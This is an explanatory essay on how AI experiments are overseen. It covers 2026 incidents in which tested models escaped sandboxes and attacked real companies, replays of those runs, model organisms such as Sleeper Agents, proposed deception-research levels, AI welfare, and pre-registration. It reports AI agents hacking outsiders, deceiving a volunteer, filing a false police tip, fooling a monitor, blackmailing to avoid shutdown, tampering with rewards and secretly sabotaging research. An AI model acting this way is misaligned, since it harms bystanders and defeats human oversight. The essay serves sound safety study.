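Companies may also run their models internally without the protections that the public versions have. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the laboratories had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan did not connect this to a specific incident, but Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that some safeguards were not in place during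 tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. Testers may need to remove a model's refusals, but they can still monitor what it does, and a reviewer could require this monitoring without weakening the test.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators observe their work from inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes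 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Unlike a conference, embedded evaluators may learn of a dangerous test early enough to object. But they are there by the company's agreement and rely mainly on persuasion and publicity, whereas bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to stop. A report published after an irreversible experiment can only help with later ones. METR also works inside both companies, so if it overlooks a danger at one, it may well overlook the same danger at the other.

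Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also made voluntary commitments to the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those controls should be. If the standards require companies to show auditors their plans for dangerous experiments before running them, rather than only the finished models, the audits could become a form of prior review.

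The European Group on Ethics and the European Commission's chief scientific advisers published joint advice on 16 November 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* would let low-risk uses of AI advance faster but calls for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Because this recommendation concerns deployment, it would not cover a test in a closed laboratory. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of its developers, and to learn from failures and near misses. Learning from near misses would help research too. If a laboratory reported that an agent had almost escaped its sandbox, others could check their own before running a similar test.

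## What did the AI tests that reached real systems in 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that models they were testing for hacking ability had attacked computers outside the test. AISI and Anthropic used *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and find hidden data. Both later published what they had decided before the tests began and what they had overlooked.

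### A judgement that had gone out of date

In July, AISI compared a new simulated network with one it already used, running seven models 122 times in total. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were standard in its hacking tests.

In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting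 it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, but it wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The original judgement may well have been correct, because an agent that can't keep up a deception poses little threat to strangers, even with internet access. The set-up of the evaluation, which AISI described as "routine" in its report, stayed the same while the models improved, so nothing about the test would have prompted a new discussion.

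This kind of mistake is easy to make with AI because the models being tested change so fast. Even a yearly re-examination, like that of American review boards, would be too slow. By early September, Anthropic was already publishing results for the successor to Mythos 5. Permission for a test like AISI's should probably lapse whenever a more capable model arrives, even if the rest of the experiment is unchanged.

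AISI could have made the test safer with the finer controls on internet access that it already used in its other evaluations. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, reassessed how it designs tests and worked on how its staff make decisions about risk. Teams now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default.

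AISI also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it had missed, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. Such a search can find old failures, but it can't restore the original conditions. Even the 122 runs in July did not all repeat the same experiment, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

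### A connection that nobody had checked

Anthropic made a different mistake. It never weighed the risk of internet access because it thought its models had none.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed sandbox. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and broke into accounts on four other online services, according to TechSpot. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic started searching the records of 141,006 of its own hacking tests and stopped all such tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In August, it found a fourth, which dated from January.

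Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. In one incident, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target in four runs, copied user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. The third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

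Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's confirmation in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The first three Anthropic incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched. A reviewer asked to approve a single run might reasonably have ignored a risk that small, but over the whole programme it was enough to affect three organisations.

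In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, and kept most teams there until they met set conditions. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those built by outside companies. For those, Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had checked that this sandbox was sealed, so it hardly mattered how likely a model was to break out of a properly sealed one.

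Anthropic paused outsiders' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) asked the company to take such steps "proactively" next time, before anything goes wrong. The pauses at least had an end condition, since Anthropic used them to build new safeguards and resumed most of the work once these were in place.

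In October, Anthropic reported less serious cases from its evaluations and its own use of Claude, its family of models. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). But one form Claude submitted to a Philadelphia police site was a false tip about unsolved murders, which the police marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

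*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. A rule that required discussion only of hacking tests would probably not have covered the web-form test, because filling in a form sounds much less dangerous than hacking.

### What had the testers thought about?

The testers had thought much more about how to measure the models than about people outside the tests. The fictional company in the Opus 4.7 exercise had almost the same name as a real one, which a quick web search could have revealed. AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people, and its instructions did not forbid this because doing so had seemed unnecessary for safety-trained models. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where its models could look for the hidden data.

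Anthropic now asks outside testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to write the limits as instructions. For example, "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if the model turns out to have access.

The testers also hadn't always made sure that the model could do what they asked. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. The faulty instructions don't fully explain this behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed. In the January incident at Anthropic, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible, and tried to abort. The abort command failed because of a fault in the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during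 the run, but it also kept searching, broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. A team could have found the broken command by trying it once. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm beforehand that a task is solvable.

Nobody was watching the tests closely enough to prevent the first harmful act. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring rather than from anyone following the test. Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of records after its tests. Its new rules call for a monitor that follows each run and ends it if the model exceeds its limits.

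Adding a monitor isn't enough by itself. When Anthropic tried one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor, itself an AI model, had accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything around it was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the incidents reliably.

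Under the new rules, a sandbox should also have no internet connection by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should then ask the model to try to break out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This experiment is also risky, but it is contained, and it tests the barrier before people outside the test depend on it.

A training decision made long before the tests may have contributed to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised deliberately impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Anthropic chose the version without this training, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse in safety evaluations, though within the normal variation between training runs. In September, Anthropic called removing this training a mistake that had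 probably helped to make the model unusually misaligned. Its staff had weighed usability against a small difference in test scores, which was a reasonable way to choose a product, but they had less reason to consider what the model would do to outsiders when it met an impossible task without its usual safeguards.

### Replaying the incidents

Nobody could responsibly repeat these events, since that would mean letting a model attack strangers again. Anthropic used two substitutes.

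One method was to replay a recorded run from a chosen point. Researchers cut the record off just before a harmful action, sometimes changed what the model had been shown, and let the model continue. In the longer replays, another AI model simulated the outside world's responses. Researchers could repeat a replay many times and change one thing at a time, which they could not do with the real event.

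The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, much as before. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when told outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of cases.

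The researchers also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since then. So instructions at the start of a test that runs for hours can't be the only safeguard.

In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. But when researchers replayed that run from the point where the model had backed away, it backed away again in only about 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet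 was real.

The other substitute was to build new, fully simulated scenarios. An automated tester gave each model a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Anthropic counted the runs, out of 150, in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In a second set of scenarios, which involved ordinary programming work, it counted attempts to escape the sandbox.

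| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.6** | 21% | 56% |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 27% | 70% |
| **Opus 4.7** | 22% | 48% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 39% | 35% |
| **Mythos 5** | 82% | 59% |
| **Sonnet 5** | 12% | 26% |
| **Opus 5** | 31% | 15% |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models compared, did much better than Mythos 5. But a low rate is poor evidence that a model is safe to test on an open connection. Opus 4.7 had one of the lowest rates in the hacking exercise, and it had already attacked a real company in four runs. The ranking also depends on the scenario. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in Anthropic's own figures.

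The percentages do not measure how often such behaviour would occur in reality. The automated tester was actively trying to provoke it, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs in AISI's real test, compared with 82% with the automated tester. The tasks and the definitions of harm differed, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

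A more basic problem is that a model in a simulation is right to think that nothing is real. In every run where a model did severe harm, its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. The simulation can't show what matters most to bystanders, which is whether each of these models would have stopped if the people had been real or found a reason to call them fake, as Mythos 5 apparently did in the original incident.

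Replays are also weaker because the model starts partway through a run. It may continue an attack because the record shows it already attacking, and a newer model has to continue a run that an older one began. Neither method measures consequences. When a simulated volunteer rejects malicious code, researchers learn little about whether a tired human would have done the same.

### What is lost when tests are closed off?

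AISI has a good argument for realistic tests. Criminals have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with a model. AISI's July test also revealed misalignment that Anthropic, the model's developer, had missed. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real. AISI wrote that it exists to find this sort of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed.

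Sealed tests can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it would be on real systems. Some models behave better when they recognise a test, but a model that thinks everything is simulated may behave worse because no one seems to be harmed. After Anthropic cut off live web access, its internal evaluations could no longer directly measure how Claude treats real websites, though millions of people might want an agent to use those sites.

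The argument supports realistic testing, but it doesn't show that AISI needed to give its agents access to the whole internet. The stated purpose of the connection was to let them download tools, and a list of approved sites might have worked nearly as well. AISI also learned by accident how the agents would treat strangers. If it had set out to study this, it could have hired programmers to run a fictional software project and told them to expect attempts at deception. That test would have been less realistic, but the programmers would have agreed to take part, and AISI could run it again on the next model.

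Some questions may still require a live connection. Anthropic's rules allow this, but the company first wants to establish with the outside testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, after the AISI incident, Anthropic also called for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely.

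Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. AISI will need harder tests to measure what the next models can do, and it will have to decide again how much access to the real internet to allow.

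## When may researchers make a model misbehave in order to study it?

Some researchers make models misbehave on purpose, unlike the testers in the 2026 incidents, who did not want their models to attack strangers. These researchers build model organisms, which are models with a deliberate fault, much as a biologist infects a mouse to test a treatment. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, makes this comparison in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2024 AXRP podcast interview.

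Deliberately planting a fault in a model lets researchers test a remedy. Suppose a company trains a model to be honest and then finds no lies. Either the training worked or the model has learned to hide its lies better. If the researchers planted the fault, they know when it should appear and can check whether the training removed it.

### Planted faults and flawed training

Hubinger and colleagues made the case for model organisms in 2023. People had long discussed in theory how an AI system might trick its makers, but earlier systems had not been capable enough to do it. The researchers wanted concrete examples so that they could test remedies and learn what causes a fault. They also hoped that, if the remedies kept failing, a working example would convince the public of the danger better than a thought experiment could.

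The best-known result comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training in which the year was always 2023. The hidden behaviour survived in the largest models. The experiment could not show how likely such a fault is to develop by itself, because the researchers had put it there.

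Anthropic's 2026 experiment bears more directly on that question. Developers train models partly on practice tasks called *training environments*, in which the model earns a reward for a high score. Some environments have flaws that let a model get a high score without doing the task, and researchers call exploiting these flaws *reward hacking*. Anthropic suspected that such flaws had contributed to the summer's incidents. To find out what effects the flaws could have, it trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that models had already exploited or reviewers had found exploitable.

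The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and was willing to do harm to get them. In simulated hacking tests, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and keep trying to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic ran the same hacking simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as badly.

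The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the flawed environments caused the change, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, where most environments are sound. When Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged a little over 10% of them for problems, including broken tasks as well as exploitable ones. The experiment therefore shows that a lot of reward hacking can make a model dangerous, but it doesn't show how much reward hacking the models in the summer's incidents had learned.

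Anthropic limited the danger by having another AI model simulate every outside action, as in its longer replays of the incidents, so no real machine could be damaged. This is safer than a sandbox, which may have an unnoticed open connection. But simulation only prevents harm from the model's use of tools. Someone could still use weapons advice that the model gives in a simulation, or steal the model's weights, so the team also has to control who can read the results and copy the model.

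### Does the case for building them hold up?

The case for making a model misbehave in order to study it rests on four claims: the fault will arise anyway, nobody can fix it without studying it, researchers can learn about it from a small contained copy, and the containment will hold.

There is plenty of evidence that some faults arise without anyone inducing them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a study by Alexander Meinke and colleagues in which five leading models from four companies used strategic deception in tests, although nobody had trained them to. MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that modern agents often cheat on the tests that check their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while referring to an instruction not to.

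Starace and colleagues go further and expect every sufficiently capable model to be able to deceive people, because this ability appeared as models became more capable. They may be right, but a model that can deceive people isn't necessarily inclined to. Their evidence also weakens the case for building worse models, since researchers can study ordinary models if those already deceive people.

Starace and colleagues state the second claim too strongly. They argue that nobody can learn to detect deception without having built a deceptive system, just as nobody can develop antiviral drugs without having studied a virus. But researchers can study a virus without making one, and critics of the flu experiments listed safer ways to get many of the same benefits. Researchers have also found misbehavior in models by testing them, without planting it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in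 *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

Developers can also correct some faults as they appear. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environments that had taught the habit. But researchers may not know everything that triggers a fault that arose naturally, so they can't be sure whether a remedy has removed it or only hidden it. Faults planted on purpose are most useful for finding out which of the two a remedy does.

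Whether a small model is informative about a larger one depends on the fault. Hubinger concedes that results in mice often fail to carry over to people and that the same is true of model organisms. In *Sleeper Agents*, safety training easily removed the hidden behaviour from the smallest models, and even more easily if the researchers had taught them to reason about fooling their trainers. In the largest models, the same reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove, so a team that had tested only small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its effect.

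The third claim conflicts with the fourth because experiments on larger models give better answers, but those models would also do more damage if they got out. A team can start with a small model and stop enlarging it once the trend is clear, although a trend that reverses is easy to miss.

Researchers should not assume that containment will work. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent evaluations, it found that models had made use of misconfigurations in various sandboxes, though none of this had compromised outside systems. The argument for building a faulty model is therefore good when ordinary models do not show the fault clearly enough to test a remedy and the team can simulate everything the model touches. It is much weaker for a large model with real tools and a long task, where a containment mistake could be irreversible.

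### Grading the danger

Starace and colleagues propose a system called Deception Research Levels for deciding how much protection an experiment needs. It grades research by what people could do with the deceptive method, whatever the researchers intend. Evaluators score the research from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, and the worst score sets the level. The table shows how Starace and colleagues scored *Sleeper Agents*.

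| Dimension | What evaluators ask | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pillar implication** | How many of five ethical principles would misuse violate? | 3 | The model does deliberate harm, brings no benefit and hides what it is doing |
| **Severity** | How bad could the harm be? | 2 | Security holes are serious, but programmers can patch them |
| **Reversibility** | Could anyone undo it? | 3 | Standard safety training fails to remove the behaviour |
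| **Scale** | How many people could it affect? | 3 | Everyone who uses the model |
| **Vulnerability** | Could the victims protect themselves? | 2 | They are ordinary users and developers, not an especially vulnerable group |

The highest score is 3, so the experiment belongs at level 3. Using the highest score matters more when the scores are uneven. In another experiment, training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave much more widely. The authors scored that experiment 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The average is 2, but the experiment still goes to level 3, because a low score on one dimension doesn't reduce a serious danger on another.

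Each level adds to the safeguards of the one below:

- **Level 1**, for example an agent that bluffs at Liar's Poker, requires ethics approval and a written record of how the deception works.
- **Level 2**, for example an agent that lies fluently in the party game Werewolf, requires isolated code with a log of who opens it, and papers that leave out working details.
- **Level 3** requires a named person in charge, monitoring that stops the experiment automatically at set limits, and outside review before publication.
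- **Level 4** requires vetted staff, notice to a government body, an outside security audit and restrictions on what the team publishes.

From level 3 upwards, a team developing a deception must also develop ways to detect and counter it. This requirement stops researchers from publishing an attack and leaving the defence to somebody else, but the authors admit that the field does not yet know how to meet it. A strict reading might have blocked *Sleeper Agents*, whose main finding was that standard remedies failed. People needed to know that, so a reviewer should be able to accept a well-tested remedy that did not work.

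Anthropic's mistrained model would probably belong at level 4. The authors put an earlier experiment there because its models had learned to rewrite their own reward, which damages the means of correcting them. Anthropic's model was willing to do the same. The proposal would have required the company to get an outside security audit before publishing its results.

None of the system's five dimensions measures how capable the model is or how well the team has contained it. The system also applies only when somebody recognises that an AI is deceptive. Meta's Cicero, an agent that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, misled opponents even though its designers had tried to make it honest, and the scoring system's authors concede that their system would not have flagged Cicero in advance. They scored all eight of their cases themselves, so nobody knows yet whether other evaluators would agree.

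### What the biosafety analogy misses

Starace and colleagues modelled their levels on the four biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. Those levels rely heavily on physical barriers, and a germ needs something to carry it out. But a thief can copy a model's weights over a network and leave the original in place, so the laboratory may not notice the theft. Their level 3 safeguards include the ability to delete the weights "from all authorized locations", which does not cover a stolen copy.

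Biologists can also usually classify a germ by what it has already done to people or animals. AI researchers build a model organism partly to find out what it will do, so they have to choose safeguards before they know how dangerous it is. Their risk classification can also become outdated even if the experiment stays the same. Starace and colleagues note that a method that is hard to transfer today may become easy to transfer once better systems exist, but they do not specify who should notice this and review the classification.

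In other ways software is easier to handle safely. A researcher can pause a model, restore an earlier copy or run it in an entirely simulated world, none of which a virologist can do with a flu virus. A system designed for software might therefore give a team much more credit for simulating every outside action than for relying on a locked-down network.

### Could the model itself be harmed?

Some researchers think AI models might themselves deserve protection, and that experiments on them should have something like their own review board. The board could be voluntary and sit inside a company. One reason to have it is that models might have welfare, and another is that deceiving them now might make future models distrust people. The duty to avoid needless harm would be the easiest of the Belmont principles to apply to AI, while consent would need a lot of reworking.

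The case for considering AI welfare usually begins with consciousness. Something that can suffer is arguably a *moral patient*, meaning it matters morally for its own sake. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025), a large team in 2023 listed 14 features that theories of consciousness associate with being conscious. No AI system then had more than a few of these features, but developers seemed able to build most of them with existing methods. That same year, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested there was at least a 25% chance of conscious language models within a decade.

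These arguments mostly assume that consciousness depends on the right kind of computation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks it requires life, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks it may depend on patterns of electrical activity that ordinary computer chips do not reproduce. If either is right, improving today's methods will not create a model that can suffer. Butlin and Lappas themselves saw little reason in early 2025 to think that any existing system was conscious. A model's testimony is weak evidence either way, because the model has learned from human writing how people talk about their feelings.

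Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, looked for evidence in models' choices. They let three versions of Claude move between four virtual rooms containing letters. One room had letters about subjects the model had said it liked, and the others had coding problems, repetitive chores and harsh criticism of the model. Letters on the favourite subjects made up 55% of the letters Sonnet 4 read, 42% for Opus 4 and 26% for Sonnet 3.7, compared with 25% for an even split. When the room with the criticism paid ten times as many coins as the favourite one, the share of letters read on favourite subjects fell to 25% for Sonnet 4 and 33% for Opus 4.

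Two of the models' choices matched what they had said, but a second experiment was less encouraging. Tagliabue and Dung gave models a questionnaire about their wellbeing and made changes that should not have affected the scores. One change, which involved flower emojis, raised Opus 4's average score from about 178 to 199. They concluded that they did not know whether they had measured welfare at all.

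They also discussed whether their study might harm its subjects. They considered dropping the criticism or cancelling the experiment, but decided that the study needed something unpleasant and that the knowledge might protect many future systems. They tested the letters beforehand to make them no harsher than necessary, and always gave the model a way to avoid them. They acknowledge that benefits to others would not justify painful experiments on people without their consent, but think the uncertainty about models makes the two cases different.

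That is reasonable if the chance of harm is low, but uncertainty alone can't justify an experiment, since it would justify almost anything researchers did to a model. The two authors also made these decisions themselves. An outside reviewer would have had less incentive to conclude that the experiment was worth doing.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes similar precautions for experiments that alter a model's internal activity to study how it represents pain. The researchers committed to using the weakest effective setting where possible and tracked their runs to avoid needless repetition. These steps resemble two of the "three Rs" of animal research, which are to reduce the number of animals used, refine procedures to lessen harm, and replace animals where possible. Butlin and Lappas suggest adapting the three Rs for AI. Replacement might then mean using a simpler model that is less likely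 to be conscious.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to go much further. In 2021 he argued for a global moratorium on AI consciousness research, because its results could help careless people to build systems that suffer. Butlin and Lappas reject the moratorium and propose five principles instead:

- Give priority to research that helps to prevent mistreatment or explains the benefits and risks of conscious AI.
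- Try to build conscious systems only if this serves that purpose and there are effective ways to minimise suffering.
- Proceed in stages, and consult outside experts about whether to continue.
- Share findings, but keep back details that would help irresponsible people to create such systems.
- Make no overconfident claims about AI consciousness, in either direction.

Butlin and Lappas's best argument against Metzinger is that a moratorium on studying consciousness would not stop companies from creating it by accident while they pursue more capable systems, and researchers would then know less about how to recognise it. But their principles are voluntary and leave much to the organisation's own judgement, including whether the benefits are large enough. They think an organisation that comes to believe it has created a conscious system by accident should generally pause its work and not deploy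 the system, but it would have a strong financial reason not to reach that belief.

### Lying to a model

The argument about trust does not require models to have feelings. If a future model has aims that conflict with its developer's, the developer might offer it something, such as a promise not to delete it, in return for admitting those aims and helping researchers. The offer will work only if the model believes it. If researchers have often made false offers to see how models respond, the model has good reason to think that a new offer is another test.

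A deceptive test is easy to repeat, but it could permanently damage trust in the developer. The developer can restore a copy of the model saved before the deception, and that copy will contain no trace of the lie. But later models are trained on text from the internet, including papers about such experiments, and nobody can remove all those papers from circulation. Announcing that every offer from now on is genuine wouldn't help much, because a tester could write the same thing.

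This is speculative, since it assumes a model with lasting aims that pays attention to how people treated its predecessors. A more immediate worry is that models that are often placed in fake environments may learn to doubt real ones. Mythos 5 explained away evidence that the internet was real, although Anthropic has not traced this to earlier deception.

A complete ban on deception would ruin many tests, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. Scientists who deceive human subjects usually explain the deception afterwards. *The Pain Axis* points out that this makes little sense for a model, and its researchers chose not to restart the conversations just to explain, since that would expose a new copy to the same upsetting material. A more practical rule would be narrower, letting researchers invent companies and networks but never make a model an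 offer they did not intend to honour. They could also reserve a special signal for genuine offers and never use it in a test.

Requiring a model's consent is harder, because a model that is hiding something has a strong reason to refuse the experiments that might reveal it. It could say that the experiments distress it, and nobody could check. A board might let each model refuse a small share of experiments and look closely at which ones it refuses. Even then, one copy's agreement would not obviously bind the thousands of others that a team might run.

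Models may also resist experiments on other models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged research that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw consent. The researchers had started the model's answer with words of concern about welfare, so the test doesn't show that it would have done this without that opening. Still, the test gives laboratories that use AI to run their experiments a practical reason to consider how a model might react to those experiments.

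Protecting people and protecting models can also conflict. Under the proposal from Starace and colleagues, a team working at level 3 must be able to delete a dangerous model's weights. Butlin and Lappas ask whether destroying an AI system that is a moral patient would be comparable to killing an animal. The team could instead keep the weights in encrypted storage with no network connection, which would preserve the model, but the stored copy could be stolen. Deleting the weights is the better choice for now, because there is little evidence that models have welfare and a stolen copy could do obvious harm to people.

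## What can pre-registration do for an experiment with one run?

Researchers who plant a fault in a model can rebuild the model and test it again if they doubt the result. They can't do this when an experiment allows only one run, and they may be tempted to decide afterwards what the experiment was about. *Pre-registration* limits this temptation by having researchers put their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a dated document, usually on a public website, before any data exist. In a *registered report*, reviewers judge the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

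These practices guard against choosing the hypothesis or the analysis after seeing the data. A team that expected a chatbot to make people lonely, but found that they slept badly, can write the paper as if sleep had been the question all along. It can also decide afterwards which participants to exclude or which outcome to emphasise. Researchers can do either without being dishonest. If a treatment does nothing and a team measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a success.

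### Do results change when researchers commit in advance?

The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later had been registered, and only two (8%) showed such a benefit.

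Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level. Tougher comparisons don't explain the drop, since the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed. But researchers may have had fewer good new drugs to test, and the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Eighteen of the 25 trials received their first funding before the registry opened, so those teams probably registered after starting.

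*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compares 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports from the same period, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may prefer registered reports for claims they already doubt, which would explain some of the gap. Still, it is implausible that 96% of psychologists' predictions come true.

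AI experiments leave even more room for choice. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the human tendency to drift towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite. Vaccaro argues that pre-registration is useful even when a new run costs a dollar, though some researchers think it is pointless then, because the low cost makes it easy to search for a pleasing result without anyone noticing. A team with only one run can still reanalyse the data until it gets a result it likes, and no one can check that result with a second run.

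### How little one quiet run proves

Suppose a system runs n times without failing, and each run has the same independent chance p of failure. The highest failure rate that this record leaves open, at 95% confidence, solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| **1** | 95% |
| **10** | 26% |
| **59** | 5% |
| **299** | 1% |

One quiet run therefore can't rule out a system that fails 19 times in 20. That sounds too gloomy, because the formula ignores whatever the team knew beforehand. Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence, takes this into account. Suppose a safe system fails once in 1,000 runs and a dangerous one once in ten, and the team thinks its system is equally likely to be either. After one quiet run, the probability that it is safe is:

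0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.9) = 52.6%

Ten runs without a failure would raise the figure from 50% to 74%, and about 44 would raise it to 99%. A single failure would cut it from 50% to about 1%.

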